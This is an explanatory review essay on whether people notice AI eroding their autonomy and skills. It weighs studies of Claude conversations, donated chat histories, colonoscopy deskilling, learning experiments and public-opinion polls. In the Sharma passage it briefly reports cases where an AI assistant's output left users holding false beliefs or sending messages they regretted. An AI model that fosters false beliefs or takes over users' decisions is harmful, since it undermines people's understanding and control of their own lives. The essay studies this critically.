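In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this research at Anthropic, and their co-author Raymond Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers could seldom tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly looked for conversations with the potential to disempower.

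A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. The potential for distorted action is mild when a user asks whether to send a message now, and severe when a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Because severe ratings are so rare, even a small error rate could distort the severe figures. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as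 severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They may not have noticed a problem, or may not have minded it. There may also have been no problem, since someone who asks for a ready-made message and gets a good one has good reason to be pleased.

In a few conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, and rated the conversations better than average. This is the study's clearest evidence of unnoticed harm, though people who hold a false belief never know it is false, whatever its source.

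To look for a trend, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations on risky topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models alone could also raise the share by reducing complaints about errors. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about errors. If improvements halve the complaints, the same 40 conversations make up 5.3% of the total instead of 4%. Because the study treats each conversation separately, it cannot show whether any individual user came to rely on Claude more.

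### What users think they ask for

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design that the question requires. Fifty-two Americans who regularly discussed personal matters with ChatGPT or Claude ranked the ways they used it, then donated their message histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

An AI model sorted the personal questions into eight groups by the role they give the system. In four of these roles, the user treats the system as an oracle that supplies the interpretation, judgment, decision or text. In the other four, the system helps users work these out for themselves. "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" is an oracle question, while asking for options is not. The share of oracle questions rose steadily over the period.

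Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent role, when random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Participants ranked having the system make decisions fourth, but it came first in their messages. Having it lay out considerations without deciding came second in their rankings and second to last in their messages.

Participants then saw a report on their own use. In written comments, 35 expressed surprise, and one asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Asked about their overall use of AI, 23 said it was more than they would like, 25 said it was about right and 4 said it was too little. When they described one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI as an oracle. These 19 may have kept up the habit partly because they were unaware of it, although nobody checked whether they later changed it. Many of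 the 25 seem to have accepted their reliance after seeing the report.

Some of the mismatch may be a disagreement about categories. The two experts who checked the classifications often differed, and a user who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" may think of the question as brainstorming. Still, 51 of the 52 accepted their report as accurate. A more important limitation is that Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants whether their use had changed. Their results show that people misjudged how they used AI overall, but do not directly show the gradual, unnoticed increase suggested by their comparison of the habit to the boiling frog.

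People also misjudge much simpler uses of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested people on short tasks such as adding 27 and 56. One group said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the tasks, but another group, who had a chatbot available, used it for 47%. On average, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. In a further experiment, some people had to start with AI and others without it. Those who started with AI chose it more often afterwards (44.5% against 27.7%) and were more inclined to think it was faster, so a little experience made the misjudgment worse. But the predictions and the behaviour came from different people, so the study cannot show that any particular person mispredicted their own behaviour.

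Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned the same 114 adults over about 14 months. An earlier five-week experiment with these participants had found no increase in self-reported dependence on AI. A year later, those who had earlier reported stronger motives of any kind for using AI reported more problematic use, meaning use that was hard to control and interfered with the rest of their lives. But the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so they could not tell whether it had grown, and they had no message histories to compare with the answers. Dependence also means different things to different people, and *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own sense of being dependent did not match the existing questionnaires.

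### Doctors without their AI system

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021, then used it on some days and not others. In the three months before the system was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

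The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other conditions changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop.

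*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly (0.54 to 0.43), and the number of advanced ones did not change. In the same study, doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors' unassisted performance had already slipped. But hurried examinations, healthier patients or anything else that lowered detection both with and without AI would produce the same pattern without any loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's results a reassuring signal.

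Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors noticed. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the results were a surprise, but one researcher's reaction is weak evidence of what the 19 doctors noticed at work. They would have had trouble noticing from their own results. On average, each did about 34 examinations without AI in the later period. Each doctor would have found adenomas in nearly ten of those patients at the old rate, and in between seven and eight at the new rate. A difference of about two patients over three months could easily be chance. Doctors also wouldn't have noticed individual misses, because a bowel looks healthy to a doctor who has missed the adenoma in it.

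Other specialists felt they were losing skill, although their hospital's figures did not show it. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital system that used AI to plan radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster, and the usual measures of success improved. Yet after a few months, staff began making remarks such as "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted approving plans too quickly. No one tested the staff without the AI, so they may have been wrong about their skills.

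### Tests of skill and estimates of skill

Randomised experiments provide better evidence that AI help can reduce how well people do without it, at least soon afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. Those who had an AI assistant for some of the problems did worse and gave up more often on later ones without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 120 students in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Such studies mostly show people learning less rather than losing a skill they already had.

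*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. A chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it. Right after each session, they judged new items alone, and their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. But their unaided accuracy before the sessions did not change significantly, and a loss of skill should have lowered that too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also points out that no group went through the month without AI.

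People's results with AI are a poor guide to how well they would do alone. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better with AI than they later did without it. But people who use AI do not always overestimate their own ability. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who could use AI freely rated their final understanding about 8 points below their unaided test score, while students without AI overrated theirs by about as much. Perhaps the students with AI knew how much of the work it had done.

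The studies that bear most directly on noticing each lack something:

| Study | Same people over time | Record of use or skill | Their own estimate | Whether they minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | No | Conversations | No | Only if they said so to Claude |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, through old messages | Use | Yes, once | Yes, after seeing a report |
| Suh and colleagues | Yes, about 14 months | No | Yes, but of problematic use only once | Partly |
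| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes, about six months | Unaided skill | No | No |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Yes, a year | Speed and plan quality, with AI | Yes, in interviews | Yes |

A study of doctors could fill the gap. Every three months, they would guess how well they would score at searching recorded colonoscopies without AI, then do the search and see their score. If their scores fell while their guesses stayed the same, they would have missed the loss. If both fell, they would have noticed it, and the researchers could ask whether it bothered them. Some might reasonably say no, just as few people with GPS regret being unable to navigate by the stars.

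### General worry and particular blindness

Opinion polls show that people are aware of AI and often wary of it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 Americans in which 64% said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In June 2026, Pew Research Center reported that more Americans expected AI to have a negative than a positive impact on them and on society. Even heavy users were more often negative (34%) than positive (23%) in early 2026 figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

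Meanwhile, AI use keeps growing. The share of Americans who never use it for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

These attitudes and habits can coexist because people base them on different evidence. Opinions about AI in general come largely from the news, which reports lost jobs and dangerous systems. People judge their own use by how it feels, and a quick, helpful answer feels fine. A teacher may worry that AI is making students stop thinking, then ask a chatbot that evening whether to accept a job offer, without seeing any connection.

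People can also worry without knowing where to look. Nearly all the observers in the slow-change experiments knew something would change, but still missed many of the changes. Someone who believes AI threatens human control may watch for a dramatic event and pay no attention to whether they or an AI planned their week.

Worry also doesn't show that a person has detected a loss. The AP-NORC question was about the speed of AI development in the United States, and someone who has never used a chatbot can answer "too fast". Other people know that they rely on AI too much but see no way to cut back, like users who are resigned to losing their privacy. One of Cheng's participants wanted to use AI less but called it "kind of unavoidable" at work.

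General worry could still matter politically. Voters can demand human control over AI even if they cannot name anything they have lost themselves, much as Christiano imagines people sensing that something is wrong before they can say what. But the rules they support will probably address the dangers they have heard about, and the habit of letting a chatbot decide could continue under all of those rules.
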